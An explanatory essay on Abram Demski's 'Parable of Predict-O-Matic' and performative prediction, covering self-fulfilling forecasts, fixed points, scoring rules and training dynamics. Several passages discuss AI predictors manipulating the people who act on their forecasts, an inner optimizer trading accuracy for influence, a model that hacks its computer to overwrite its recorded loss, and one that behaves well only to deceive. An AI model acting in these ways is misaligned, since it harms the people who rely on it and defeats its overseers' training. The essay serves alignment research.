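# Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic": predictors that shape what they predict

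## The story and the problem it poses

"The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is a short story about a machine that answers any question about the future, and whose answers change what happens. Abram Demski published it on 15 October 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post early ideas. He then worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory behind safe AI. His best-known work, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile by the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, is *Embedded Agency*, a survey he wrote with Scott Garrabrant. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) objected that traditional theories of rational action put the agent outside its environment, when real agents are part of the world and have to reason about themselves as well. A forecasting machine with a large audience is in a similar position, because its forecasts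 are part of the world it is predicting.

The story is the second of six posts in Demski's sequence *Partial Agency* (2019). In the first, a technical post also called *Partial Agency*, Demski asked why training so often yields systems that pursue a goal through some channels of influence but not others, as when a predictor changes its beliefs to fit the facts without trying to change the facts. The story is an informal companion to that post. Demski later explained that fiction was much easier to write because characters could state their views confidently and he could leave out the caveats.

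### The plot

This account of the plot is approximate and relies on Demski's companion posts and readers' replies. The Predict-O-Matic is a general prediction machine. Demski left its workings vague, but he later said he had pictured "basically gradient descent", in a comment on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), John Maxwell's reply to the story, published two days after it. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. After each forecast, once the true outcome is known, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that would have brought the forecast closer to that outcome.

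The problem arises because the machine's forecasts influence events. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (Nuño Sempere, 2020) quotes the line "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise," and many people will also vote based on its forecasts. In the first conversation, an intern argues that several different forecasts would each come true if the machine gave them, so it must choose among them somehow. An engineer disagrees, saying that the machine keeps one internal model of how probable events are and simply reports what that model contains. For the engineer, asking how probable an event is given that the machine predicts it is the same as asking how probable the event is given the event, which is always one.

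A mathematician contrasts the machine with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and keeps whatever gets the most reward. The Predict-O-Matic's training only pulls its outputs toward what people have already observed. This doesn't guarantee self-fulfilling prophecies, and the forecasts could just as well go in circles or wander forever.

The later conversations raise darker worries. One is that a machine built to minimize prediction error might favour a bleak, uniform world because such a world is easy to predict. An economist raises nearly the opposite worry by comparing the training process to a betting market, where anyone able to cause a surprise, such as an assassination, can profit by betting on it first. In the ninth part, the narration moves inside the machine, to "a large cluster of connections which thinks strategically". Training keeps this cluster because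 its output is mostly useful, but the cluster deliberately influences people, sacrificing some accuracy to do so.

No one character represents Demski's own opinion. He wrote that he meant the ending partly to show that nobody had got it right, because the subject is so complicated. He also said that the debate over whether things would turn out well was mostly a frame, and that he was interested in the narrower question of how such a system would behave.

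### When a forecast changes its own odds

The Predict-O-Matic is an *oracle AI*, a system built only to answer questions or make forecasts and not to act in the world. The idea is attractive because such a system seems to have few ways of doing damage. But when millions of people act on an answer, it helps cause what happens, which undermines the usual account of what it means to forecast well.

On the usual account, a forecaster earns a score that depends on the forecast and the outcome. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which honesty earns the best expected score. The quadratic rule, for instance, charges a forecaster who announced probability p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. When the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

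q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right contains p, and it is zero when p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. The second term measures how uncertain the event is, which the forecast cannot reduce. This assumes that q stays the same whatever p the forecaster chooses.

Publishing a forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. The *reaction function* f gives the event's true probability, f(p), once the forecast p is public. A forecast is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after it is announced.

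Suppose a bank's depositors act on public forecasts of whether it will fail. If the forecast probability of failure is below 50%, they leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 20%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, many of them withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 95%. A forecast of 30% is therefore too high, because the risk after the announcement is 20%, and a forecast of 60% is too low, because the risk is then 95%. Only forecasts of 20% and 95% are right.

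An auditor could not fault a machine for giving either forecast. If it gave a hundred such banks a 95% chance of failure, about 95 would fail, and its record would look excellent. The depositors would prefer the other forecast, but an instruction to be accurate does not include their preferences. The choice between the two numbers therefore depends on something else, whether where the machine's estimates happened to start or a search going on inside it, and that choice also determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

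The example is artificial, with its sharp threshold at 50%, but the pattern is common. In his exchange with Maxwell, Demski mentioned money, which has value because everyone expects it to keep its value. A sufficiently trusted forecaster could disturb that. Demski also mentioned fashion, where common knowledge of a trend can sustain it, as it long did for neckties in business, or undermine it, since some trends lose their point once everyone follows them.

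### An older argument about public predictions

Economists were arguing about this decades before machine learning existed. The history in *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann. In the 1920s many of Morgenstern's colleagues hoped that new statistical methods would let them predict the course of the economy. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this hope was misplaced, because a forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and so invalidated the forecast. He thought social events were fundamentally different in this respect from natural ones such as the weather, which forecasts don't affect.

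Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite effect, in which the forecast comes true. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) credits him with coining the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief about a situation that provokes new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. His example, also about a bank, is an invented story set in 1932 in which a run by depositors ruins the flourishing Last National Bank. Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination.

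Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first, which is hard to check. In the example above, the forecast of 95% meets this condition if the bank's risk would have been 20% without a forecast. But once the forecast is out, the risk is 95%, and the evidence that would have shown the forecast to be false no longer exists. It is therefore more convenient to call any forecast self-fulfilling if it comes true partly because someone made it.

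In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, replied to Morgenstern mathematically. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which may, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. Simon showed that if the reaction function is continuous, there is a figure a pollster can publish that already allows for its own influence on voters. This answered an objection he had raised himself, that adjusting the figure for its effect on voters would change that effect and call for another adjustment, and so on without end. Because such a figure exists, the pollster does not need to adjust step by step.

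To prove this, consider the gap f(p) − p, where p and f(p) are both probabilities and so lie between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the gap is f(0), which cannot be negative. At p = 1 it is f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Because the gap changes continuously, it must equal zero for some p, and there f(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the same argument as a drawing exercise: a line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed point theorem proves the same result for forecasts of many quantities at once.

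This argument allows the curve to meet the diagonal more than once, as the bank example shows. If the probability of failure climbs steadily from 20% to 95% as the forecast goes from 45% to 55%, instead of jumping at 50%, the reaction function is continuous, and 20% and 95% are still fixed points. Between them, the curve must cross from below the diagonal to above it, which creates a third fixed point at about 48.8%. This middle fixed point is unstable. If the forecast is 49%, the real risk is 50%. Correcting the forecast to 50% raises the risk to 57.5%, and correcting it again raises the risk to 95%. If the forecast starts at 48.5%, repeated corrections lower it to 20%.

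Simon applied this to elections. He showed that at least one accurate forecast always leaves the winner unchanged, but that there may be others, equally accurate once published, that change who wins. Suppose 48% of voters intend to support a candidate, and a clear forecast in either direction shifts ten points of the vote toward the predicted winner. A forecast of 38% comes true and the candidate loses, as would have happened without a forecast, but a forecast of 58% also comes true, and the candidate wins.

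The theorem depends on continuity. Suppose the government rescues a second bank whenever the forecast probability of failure is 50% or higher. The bank then fails with probability 10% if the forecast is at least 50%, and with probability 90% if it is lower, so every possible forecast is wrong. Smoothing out the jump makes a forecast of 50% accurate, but a forecaster who started elsewhere might have trouble finding it. Traffic predictions are somewhat similar, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, because drivers who hear that a road is clear go there and fill it. Sempere suggests a more serious case from the 2014 Ebola epidemic. A forecast published that summer put the possible toll at 1.4 million cases by early 2015 without further intervention. It proved a gross overestimate, perhaps partly because it helped trigger the international response.

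So Morgenstern was wrong that publishing a forecast must spoil it. But the 1954 result shows only that an accurate public forecast exists. It does not show how the forecaster could learn the reaction function, or which fixed point to prefer when there are several. Economists took up the idea, but machine learning researchers went on assuming that predictions did not affect their data until the field of performative prediction emerged in 2020. The Predict-O-Matic's makers train it on the same assumption, and then let everybody hear its predictions.

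### How readers received it

The story did well on LessWrong, where the topic page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* lists it at 364 points and 43 comments, compared with 40 points for the more careful notes Demski posted two days later. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) called the story "a great read" and predicted that a fairly wide range of readers would get something out of it, though MIRI was Demski's employer.

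One reader, Maxwell, doubted that a predictor with no special concept of itself would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, and offered $100 to the first person who could crisply explain how such a machine might go wrong. Demski replied that "going wrong" could mean half a dozen things, from a tendency toward self-fulfilling prophecies to strategic manipulation of the world for any purpose. More than a year later, another reader, Sempere, looked for real cases. Some of his examples are well documented, but he describes others as speculative.

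One reviewer on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, thought the story was an extremely useful illustration of how a seemingly harmless AI could cause trouble, but strongly disliked the ninth part. In that part, the machine influences people's personalities at the expense of its short-term accuracy, which the reviewer felt contradicted everything before it. The reviewer would have minded much less if the machine had manipulated people in order to predict them better.

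The objection is fair if we consider only the characters' arguments. Nearly all the characters assume that training rewards accuracy and ask what a machine shaped by that reward would do, and it doesn't follow from those premises that the machine would throw accuracy away. But Demski seems to have intended the ending to depart from them. When a colleague, Evan Hubinger, pointed out that the characters consider only how the machine performs in the long run and overlook the kinds of system that training might produce along the way, Demski agreed and said the ending was in part a nod to that possibility. On this reading, the ninth part shows an *inner optimizer*, a part of the trained model that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. It could give up some accuracy for that goal as long as it remained useful enough for training to keep it.

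## The case that a trained predictor does not steer on purpose

A training procedure that penalizes every inaccurate answer would penalize a machine for giving up accuracy to influence people, as the machine in the story's ninth part does. In *Partial Agency*, Demski argued that ordinary training tends to remove such behaviour, even when the behaviour would make the machine more accurate overall.

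### Why manipulation loses out

Suppose a predictor answers one question on Monday and another on Tuesday, and a slightly wrong answer on Monday would change events so that Tuesday's question became much easier. The predictor would score better over the two days by giving the wrong answer. But gradient descent adjusts the network after each question separately. On Monday it weakens whichever parts of the network produced the wrong answer. On Tuesday it strengthens whichever parts produced the good answer, and these need not be the parts that made the question easy. Demski compares parts that only help answer Tuesday's question to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without contributing to it. The manipulative part takes all of Monday's weakening but gets only a share of Tuesday's strengthening, so its influence on the answers may shrink.

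The effect is easiest to calculate for a Bayesian predictor, which combines the forecasts of many hypotheses. After each outcome, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that outcome. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight and differ only in that one, the manipulator, distorts its Monday answer, while the other, the free-rider, does not. The manipulator then scores 0.1 nats lower on Monday (the nat is the unit of the logarithmic score). This means it gave the actual outcome about 90% of the probability that the free-rider gave it. If the distortion makes Tuesday's question easier by one nat, both hypotheses gain that nat, because they face the same question. They would share a gain of any size, so only the Monday loss changes their relative weight. The ratio of the manipulator's weight to the free-rider's shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.1)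 each round, to 37% after ten rounds and about 0.7% after 50. By then the manipulator has too little weight to distort the combined forecast, and Tuesday's question is hard again.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, gives earlier actions credit for later rewards, so a system trained that way can learn to accept a lower reward now to get a higher one later.

One reader suggested that Demski's argument depended on treating the training examples as independent of one another. Demski replied that it also applies to Solomonoff induction, which makes no such assumption. Solomonoff induction is an idealized Bayesian method whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the data, with shorter programs starting at higher weights. The method adjusts each program's weight according to how well it predicted, regardless of how much it contributed to the announced forecast. A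 program with a tiny weight can therefore benefit from the leading program's manipulation, and it keeps gaining weight until the leading program no longer controls the output.

Hubinger raised the separate problem that a model that pursues its goal through every available channel may be simpler than one that ignores some of them, and learning methods tend to favour simple models. Demski agreed that manipulators might therefore be common in practice, but held that they would still lose in the long run. How long that takes depends on the manipulator's initial advantage and how much of it is lost each round. In Solomonoff induction, each bit saved doubles a program's starting weight, so a manipulator 20 bits shorter than its free-riding rival would begin with about a million times the weight. If it lost 0.1 nats a round relative to the rival, the rival would overtake it after 139 rounds. At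 0.001 nats a round, that would take nearly 14,000 rounds.

Another reader thought that evolutionary algorithms would be an exception to the argument. These algorithms keep the best performers in a population of models and copy them with small changes, so a model that made future questions easier might score better later and survive. Demski pointed out that the rest of the population would face the same easier questions, and the reader withdrew the objection in November 2019. The objection would have been a good one if each model had been tested in its own simulated copy of the world, where its rivals could not share the gain.

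Demski recognized that the argument does not rule out inner optimizers and that it covers only sacrifices made on one question for the sake of another. He explained the second gap four days after publishing the story, when he tried to define *myopia*. In the strict sense, a myopic system optimizes each answer only for that answer's score. Such a system would not give a bad answer on Monday to help itself on Tuesday, but it could still pick an answer that makes itself true, because the benefit comes on the same question. If the machine tells the depositors of the first bank that failure is 95% likely, the forecast is accurate, so a free-rider has no loss to avoid. A rival hypothesis that kept giving 20% would fall behind the 95% forecast by about 1.3 nats a round.

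### Whether the machine would look for such answers

Maxwell doubted that a trained predictor would steer on purpose. He called today's learning algorithms "dualists" because they process data about themselves in the same way as any other data. A dualist Predict-O-Matic might learn that a device called the Predict-O-Matic exists and that people act on its forecasts. But it would not identify that device with the calculation it was running, so it would have no reason to search for a forecast that stays true after it is announced.

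Maxwell gave the example of a famous stock analyst who plans a column saying that a company is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realizes that the column would make investors sell, so the shares would no longer be overvalued. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that will still be right after people have read it. A system that only turns data into predictions does not do this extra search.

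He also objected to the assumption, made by the engineer in the story, that the machine could take its own forecast as given. The machine can't use its forecast as an input before it has finished making it. If it simulated itself to learn the forecast, the simulated machine would have to simulate itself too, and so on forever, unless something stopped the process and substituted a rougher model. Demski replied that a machine could know a lot about its own output without a full simulation, provided its forecasts had become fairly regular.

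Hubinger again argued from simplicity. If the training data contain enough information about the predictor, the network has to model the predictor. It would then hold the same information both in the machinery that makes predictions and in its model of the world. Since training favours simple networks, he expected it to merge the two, producing the kind of self-model that Maxwell thought would need special code. Maxwell objected that a compression program has no special advantage in compressing its own source code. Hubinger answered that nearly everything about how a modern network predicts is in the trained part, which training simplifies, but the two did not reach agreement.

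Hubinger's argument makes it plausible that a network could have a simple way to compute its own prediction in advance. But simplicity alone does not explain why the network would also choose that prediction for its effects.

Maxwell later weakened his own case in a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. He imagined a machine that has learned that a certain device's forecasts always come true. Suppose the machine drafts its prediction like a story, revising it until the parts agree. If the device's forecast in the story would change events, the machine revises the forecast to match the new events, then the events to match the new forecast, and it may stop only at a fixed point, where the two agree. The device could be the machine itself or a different predictor, so this process doesn't require self-awareness.

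His $110 prize went to a commenter called Bunthut for a stranger example. Suppose the machine's rough model of the metal box on the desk is that the box makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. A low figure would lead them to neglect the records and rely on paper, which needs paperclips. The machine infers that the box will give the lowest figure that would come true. It gives that figure because it would be accurate, and doing so makes the rough model correct. The example shows that this is possible, but it doesn't explain how a machine would come to have such an odd model.

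### Training on past events and on live ones

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought the disagreement depended on how the machine is trained. In *offline training*, the outcomes are already fixed when the machine makes its forecasts, so it can't affect them. Finnveden agreed that a machine trained this way would probably end up as Maxwell described. In *online training*, the machine makes live forecasts and is scored against events that those forecasts may have influenced. A model that correctly accounts for its own influence will then forecast better than one that doesn't, so Finnveden expected enough training and exploration to favor it. Maxwell accepted that rewarding live forecasts could have that effect, and said he had been thinking of supervised learning, in which a system learns from fixed examples. Finnveden added that the builders might believe they were still doing ordinary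 supervised learning after their machine had begun to affect its own data.

Most published language-model forecasters of 2025 and 2026 learn offline, from questions that have already been resolved. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used about 100,000 past questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket and let the model search only for information published before each question's cutoff date. The system in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gathers evidence on live questions, but its developers train the predicting part on stored evidence after the events are over. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It collects forecasts on about 500 questions each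 evening, scores them the next evening and then updates the model. However, its forecasts are unlikely to have much effect on events such as the next day's temperature in Dallas.

### Self-fulfilling answers without an aim

Online training can produce self-fulfilling forecasts even if no part of the machine searches for them. Suppose a machine forecasts the chance of failure for a long series of banks like the first one, with a threshold at 50% and fixed points at 20% and 95%. After each bank, training moves the forecast a tenth of the way toward the outcome, counting a failure as 100% and survival as 0%. On average, a machine that starts at 30% drifts down to about 21% after 20 banks, and one that starts at 60% climbs to about 91%. Both approach an accurate forecast, and which one they approach depends only on where they start.

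Luck can also matter. If the machine's forecast is 48% and the next bank happens to fail, the forecast rises to 53.2%. That is over the threshold, so the following bank will probably fail too, and the machine will probably end up at the ruinous fixed point instead of the harmless one.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, described an even simpler case in a comment on Maxwell's post. There are two possible outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1%. If it predicts B, B always happens. In the machine's model, A has a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the prediction, and the machine picks each prediction at random according to its current estimate of that probability. Kosoy assumed random picks because questions with long answers, such as the text of a future speech, have too many possible answers to list with their probabilities, and the most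 likely one may be quite atypical.

If the machine predicts B with frequency f, then B happens with frequency

f + 0.01(1 − f),

which is slightly more than f unless f is already 1. The machine raises its estimate of B to match, predicts B more often and so causes more of it. Kosoy's sketch of a proof shows that the frequency eventually reaches 1, as long as the machine initially gives some probability to every range of possible frequencies. Nothing in the machine favours B. It wins because predictions of B come true slightly more reliably.

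The speed depends heavily on how the machine uses old data. Suppose a machine starts by always predicting A and relearns the frequency from each large batch of recent events. It would predict B 63% of the time after 100 batches and 99% after 500. Kosoy's Bayesian learner counts all past rounds equally, so each new round matters less than the one before. Once it had a long history, halving how often it predicted A would take about 10^30 times as many rounds as it had already seen. In practice, early luck would largely determine how often such a machine predicted B.

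In the same discussion, Demski describes a person who often does what the machine predicts. The person keeps asking it what they will do, and their behaviour becomes a little more regular. The machine learns the new patterns, especially the predictions that work best as suggestions, and the person becomes even more predictable. Demski thought that the machine and the person together carry out a kind of optimization, though the learning algorithm never searches for a fixed point. If the machine learned to anticipate this process, it could predict the end state immediately.

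Other learners never settle, as the mathematician in the story warned. The second bank, with its government rescue, is an example. If training fully corrects the forecast each time, a forecast of 10% leads to a risk of 90%, the corrected forecast of 90% leads to a risk of 10%, and the cycle repeats. If the corrections are small, the forecast hovers around 50%, while the real risk keeps jumping between 10% and 90%.

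### Where stop-gradient training settles

The training in the bank example contains a *stop-gradient*. It adjusts the forecast to fit the outcome while treating the outcome as given, so the forecast gets no credit for having changed the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out where such training can end. The quadratic penalty is (p − y)², with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if not. With y held fixed, gradient descent moves p by an amount proportional to y − p. Since y equals 1 with probability f(p), the average move is proportional to

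f(p) − p.

This is zero only when f(p) = p, so training can settle only at a fixed point. The same is true of other smooth scoring rules if the honest forecast has a strictly better expected score than any other.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that training settles at a fixed point if it starts close enough to that point, takes small enough steps and the forecast has only limited influence there. For a yes-or-no question, limited influence means that a one-point change in the forecast changes the true probability by less than one point. Questions with more possible answers can require a stricter limit. In their bank-run example, the reaction function is smooth and has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. A one-point rise in the forecast raises the risk of a run by 0.4 points near 10% and by 0.64 points near 90%, so training can settle at either. Near 60% it raises the risk by about 1.2 points,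 so that fixed point is unstable and training moves away from it, toward 10% or 90%. The proof covers the average update. For training on single, noisy outcomes, the paper relies on a similar theorem from research on performative prediction.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), a post that preceded the paper, saw two advantages in such a machine: its forecasts would be honest, and it would not choose among fixed points to serve a goal. They still thought it safest to ask only about things the machine cannot influence, because the starting point might happen to lead to a harmful forecast.

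The result also depends on the training method. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that it fails for policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods that try out varied answers and reinforce those that scored well, including any that scored well because they changed the outcome. A stop-gradient can also fail less visibly if developers compare several training procedures by their total score over a long run. They will then tend to pick one that exploits the machine's influence, even if no single update rewards doing so.

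Han and colleagues train their live forecaster with GRPO, a policy-gradient method. For each question the model produces four forecasts, and training reinforces those that score better than the group's average on the single real outcome. A forecast that made the event easier to predict would raise all four scores about equally and so gain no advantage, much as Demski's manipulator gained none over its free-riding rivals. But if the operators published one of the four and people acted on it, that forecast could beat the other three by making itself true, and training would reinforce it.

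## The case that a predictor can come to choose the future

### Plans that rivals cannot exploit

Demski argues that free-riders win because manipulation makes a question easier for every part of the network. He warned in *Partial Agency* that this might stop being true once one part becomes an inner optimizer, because the other parts might lack the information to benefit from its plans.

Suppose a predictor's answer on Monday leads a company to choose one supplier out of many, and the question on Tuesday is which one it chose. A hypothesis that includes a plan for Monday's answer to cause a particular choice already contains Tuesday's answer, while its rivals' answers are guesses. If the plan loses 0.1 nats on Monday, as in the earlier example, but gains one nat on Tuesday that its rivals don't, the hypothesis's weight relative to a rival grows by a factor of e^0.9, about 2.5, each round.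 Similarly, if a single coherent structure in a neural network produced both answers, training would weaken it on Monday but give it all of Tuesday's strengthening, and would keep improving it.

This advantage lasts only until the rivals learn the pattern. If the company chose the same supplier every week, even a crude statistical learner would soon predict the choice just as well, and the planner would again lose 0.1 nats a round. To keep the advantage, the plans have to vary or be too complicated to learn, which probably requires an inner optimizer that is already much better at planning than the rest of the network.

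Demski also pointed out that an inner optimizer could answer every training question without manipulating anything and still have goals that extend far beyond those questions. Kosoy raised a similar problem, in which a hypothesis may predict well until it can gain from a single harmful answer. As long as its forecasts match those of the best honest hypothesis, it loses no weight, even over a million questions. The penalty for the harmful answer comes only after people have acted on it. This strategy sacrifices less accuracy than the one in the ninth part of the story, where the machine keeps giving up accuracy.

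### A model that pursues the recorded loss

In a comment on Demski's post, Wei Dai described how a model could cheat even if it were myopic, meaning that it aimed only to do well on the current question. During training, the computer stores the model's measured error, or loss, in memory. The model might learn to minimise that stored number instead of answering accurately. On ordinary questions, the two goals lead to the same behaviour. But a model that had learned enough about the computer might output text that triggered a bug in the software reading it, take over the machine and overwrite the number. Demski agreed that myopia doesn't rule this out.

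Another commenter would have been very surprised if training produced such a model. They compared training to evolution, which gave animals goals they can sense directly, such as avoiding pain, rather than the goal of spreading their DNA, which an animal would need a complex model of the world even to represent. They saw the number in a memory location as a similarly awkward goal for a question-answering model. Wei Dai replied that models with simpler goals would score worse if the training questions were varied enough, so training with enough computing power should eventually favour a model that pursues the recorded loss. He thought it quite plausible that something else would happen first, such as training producing a model that behaves well only to deceive. A third commenter added that some recorded answers are wrong, and that a model pursuing the recorded answer would score better on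 those than one pursuing the true answer. The commenters disagree largely about how much training it would take to produce a model that pursues the recorded loss, and none of them gave an estimate.

### What a score-maximizing forecaster does to the bank

A forecaster can also steer events without long-term plans or tampering if it chooses each forecast to maximize its expected score, taking its own influence into account. Let the score be 1 minus the quadratic penalty, so that S(p, y) = 1 − (p − y)² for outcome y. If p is a fixed point, its expected score is 1 − p(1 − p). For the first bank, the forecast of 20% scores 0.84 and the forecast of 95% scores 0.9525. The forecaster therefore announces 95%, an honest forecast that probably ruins the bank.

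Stop-gradient training could also end at 95%, but only if its starting point or chance led it there. The score-maximizing forecaster instead compares the two futures and picks the more predictable one, whether or not the bank fails. If the safe fixed point had been 3% instead of 20%, it would have scored 0.9709, and the forecaster would have picked it and saved the bank.

The same thing happens with other scoring rules. Let G(p) be the expected score for announcing p when p is also the true probability. For every strictly proper rule, G is strictly convex, meaning its graph curves upward. If the rule treats the event and its absence symmetrically, the graph's lowest point is at 50%, and fixed points score better the further they are from 50%. With an asymmetric rule the lowest point may be elsewhere, but, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, the best-scoring fixed point is always either the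 highest or the lowest. For example, the rule with G(p) = (1 − p)² gives the 20% forecast 0.64 and the 95% forecast 0.0025. This rule would save the bank, but the builders would have to know in advance which outcome they wanted in order to choose it.

### Why the best forecast is usually inaccurate

The forecast in the bank example is at least accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is unusual, because the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point, meaning it doesn't match the probabilities that result from making it.

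Their proof uses a standard formula. Under a proper rule, the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q equals

G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g is the slope of G. When the forecast influences the event, q becomes f(p). The slope of the whole expression with respect to p is then

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

Unless the best forecast is 0% or 100%, this slope is zero there, and rearranging gives

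p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the forecast's error. It can be zero only if f′(p) = 0, meaning that a small change in the forecast would not affect the event, or if g(p) = 0, which for a symmetric rule happens only at 50%. The bank's fixed points meet the first condition because the reaction function is flat at 20% and 95%. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild conditions, if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, the probability that the best forecast is a fixed point between 0% and 100% is zero.

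For the quadratic score, g(p) = 2p − 1 and g′(p) = 2, so the error is f′(p)(p − ½). Take the reaction function f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, which might describe a ballot measure whose chances improve slightly when people expect it to pass. Its only fixed point is 60%. The equation becomes

p − 0.45 − 0.25p = 0.25(p − 0.5),

and its solution is p = 0.65. The forecaster announces 65%, although the measure then has a 61.25% chance of passing. The exaggeration costs about 0.0014 in accuracy but makes the result more predictable, which is worth about 0.0027. The net gain is tiny, but it is enough for a forecaster that cares about nothing else. An auditor would need to check nearly 700 such forecasts before the gap exceeded two standard errors.

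Stronger influence makes the exaggeration much worse. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the only fixed point is again 60%, but the expected score rises all the way to p = 1. The forecaster therefore scores best by calling the event certain, although it then happens only 80% of the time. The logarithmic score is safer here because its penalty is infinite when an event forecast as certain doesn't happen. Even so, the best forecast under that score is about 82%, which makes the true probability about 71%.

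In the smooth bank-run example from the previous section, the fixed points at 10% and 90% have the same quadratic score, 0.91. The forecaster does better than either by announcing that a run is certain. The actual risk is then 94.6%, and the expected score is 0.946.

### How large the errors can be

The error formula also puts an upper limit on the error. If a one-point change in the forecast never changes the true probability by more than L points, the error is at most L times the largest value of |g/g′|. That value is 0.5 for the quadratic score and about 0.22 for the logarithmic score. With L = 0.25, the error is at most 12.5 points under the quadratic score and about 5.6 under the logarithmic. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and dividing these limits by 1 − L gives the farthest the forecast can be from it.

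Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear reaction functions. The straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases.

For yes-or-no questions, a steeper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g/g′ is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. When L = 0.5, K has to be 50 to limit the error to one percentage point. A small misreport then lowers the expected score about 4,200 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Training on such a score would do little to make a model accurate around 50%, and nobody would pay human experts on such a scale. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with the same guarantee has this kind of exponential imbalance. The exponential rule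 still favours some fixed points over others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function with a given L.

These results describe the best forecast for a system that can compute its reaction function and uses it to maximize its score. Stop-gradient training doesn't reward using the reaction function this way, but an inner optimizer that optimized for the score might do so anyway.

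### Why a market rewards surprise

The economist in the story feared that a betting market would encourage assassinations. That seems incompatible with the idea that a high score comes from a predictable world.

Unlike a lone forecaster with an absolute score, a trader profits only by improving on the current price. Under logarithmic scoring, a trader who moves the price of an event from r to p earns ln(p/r) if the event happens. Someone who can secretly cause an event priced at 1% can push the price almost to 100%, cause the event and earn about ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Preventing the event would earn only about 0.01 nats, because the market price already implied a 99% chance that it wouldn't happen. The lone forecaster would have no preference between the two, since either way it could make a confident forecast that came true. Absolute scores therefore reward making the world predictable, while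 relative scores reward making it surprising to everyone else. The trader needs secrecy because others who discovered the plan would drive up the price before the trader could buy.

A suspected case in Paris shows how this can work with very little money. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), a trader on Polymarket staked $119 on the temperature in Paris passing the equivalent of 64°F on 15 April 2026, and made a profit of $21,398. The market relied on a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport, which recorded a sudden spike that no other station in the area picked up. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* gives the market's estimate as under 1% and puts the total winnings from the unusual readings at around $34,000. A CNN report by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates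 suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, describes two successful bets on unexpected spikes that April. France's weather service filed a complaint about tampering, but the cause was unconfirmed and police were still investigating when NPR reported the story. If someone did heat the sensor, they decided the bet by changing the reading, without changing the weather.

Exchanges already try to keep such people out. In February 2026, Kalshi, another betting site, fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 and suspended them for five years for trading on their own candidacy, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*.

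The comparison applies only partly to a trained predictor. In a Bayesian predictor, a hypothesis gains weight by beating the combined forecast, much as a trader gains money by beating the price. If it correctly gave near certainty to an event that the combined forecast put at 1%, its weight would grow about a hundredfold. But unlike the trader with the hair dryer, a hypothesis can influence the world only through the machine's announced answers. If it pushed up the forecast for an event, it would gain less weight from predicting that event correctly. It would have to cause the event through the machine's answer to some other question, as in the supplier example, and it would already need enough weight to affect that answer. The economist's worry therefore depends on the same kind of inner planner as Demski's.

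### Early experiments

The first experiments on these incentives used very small learners. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners would accept a worse result now to make later rounds easier, although their training was supposed to optimize only the current round's result.

In one test, the learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so predicting zero for each minimized the expected error in that round. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would not vary in the next round. Doing so raised the expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round and made the next round easier to predict. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this.

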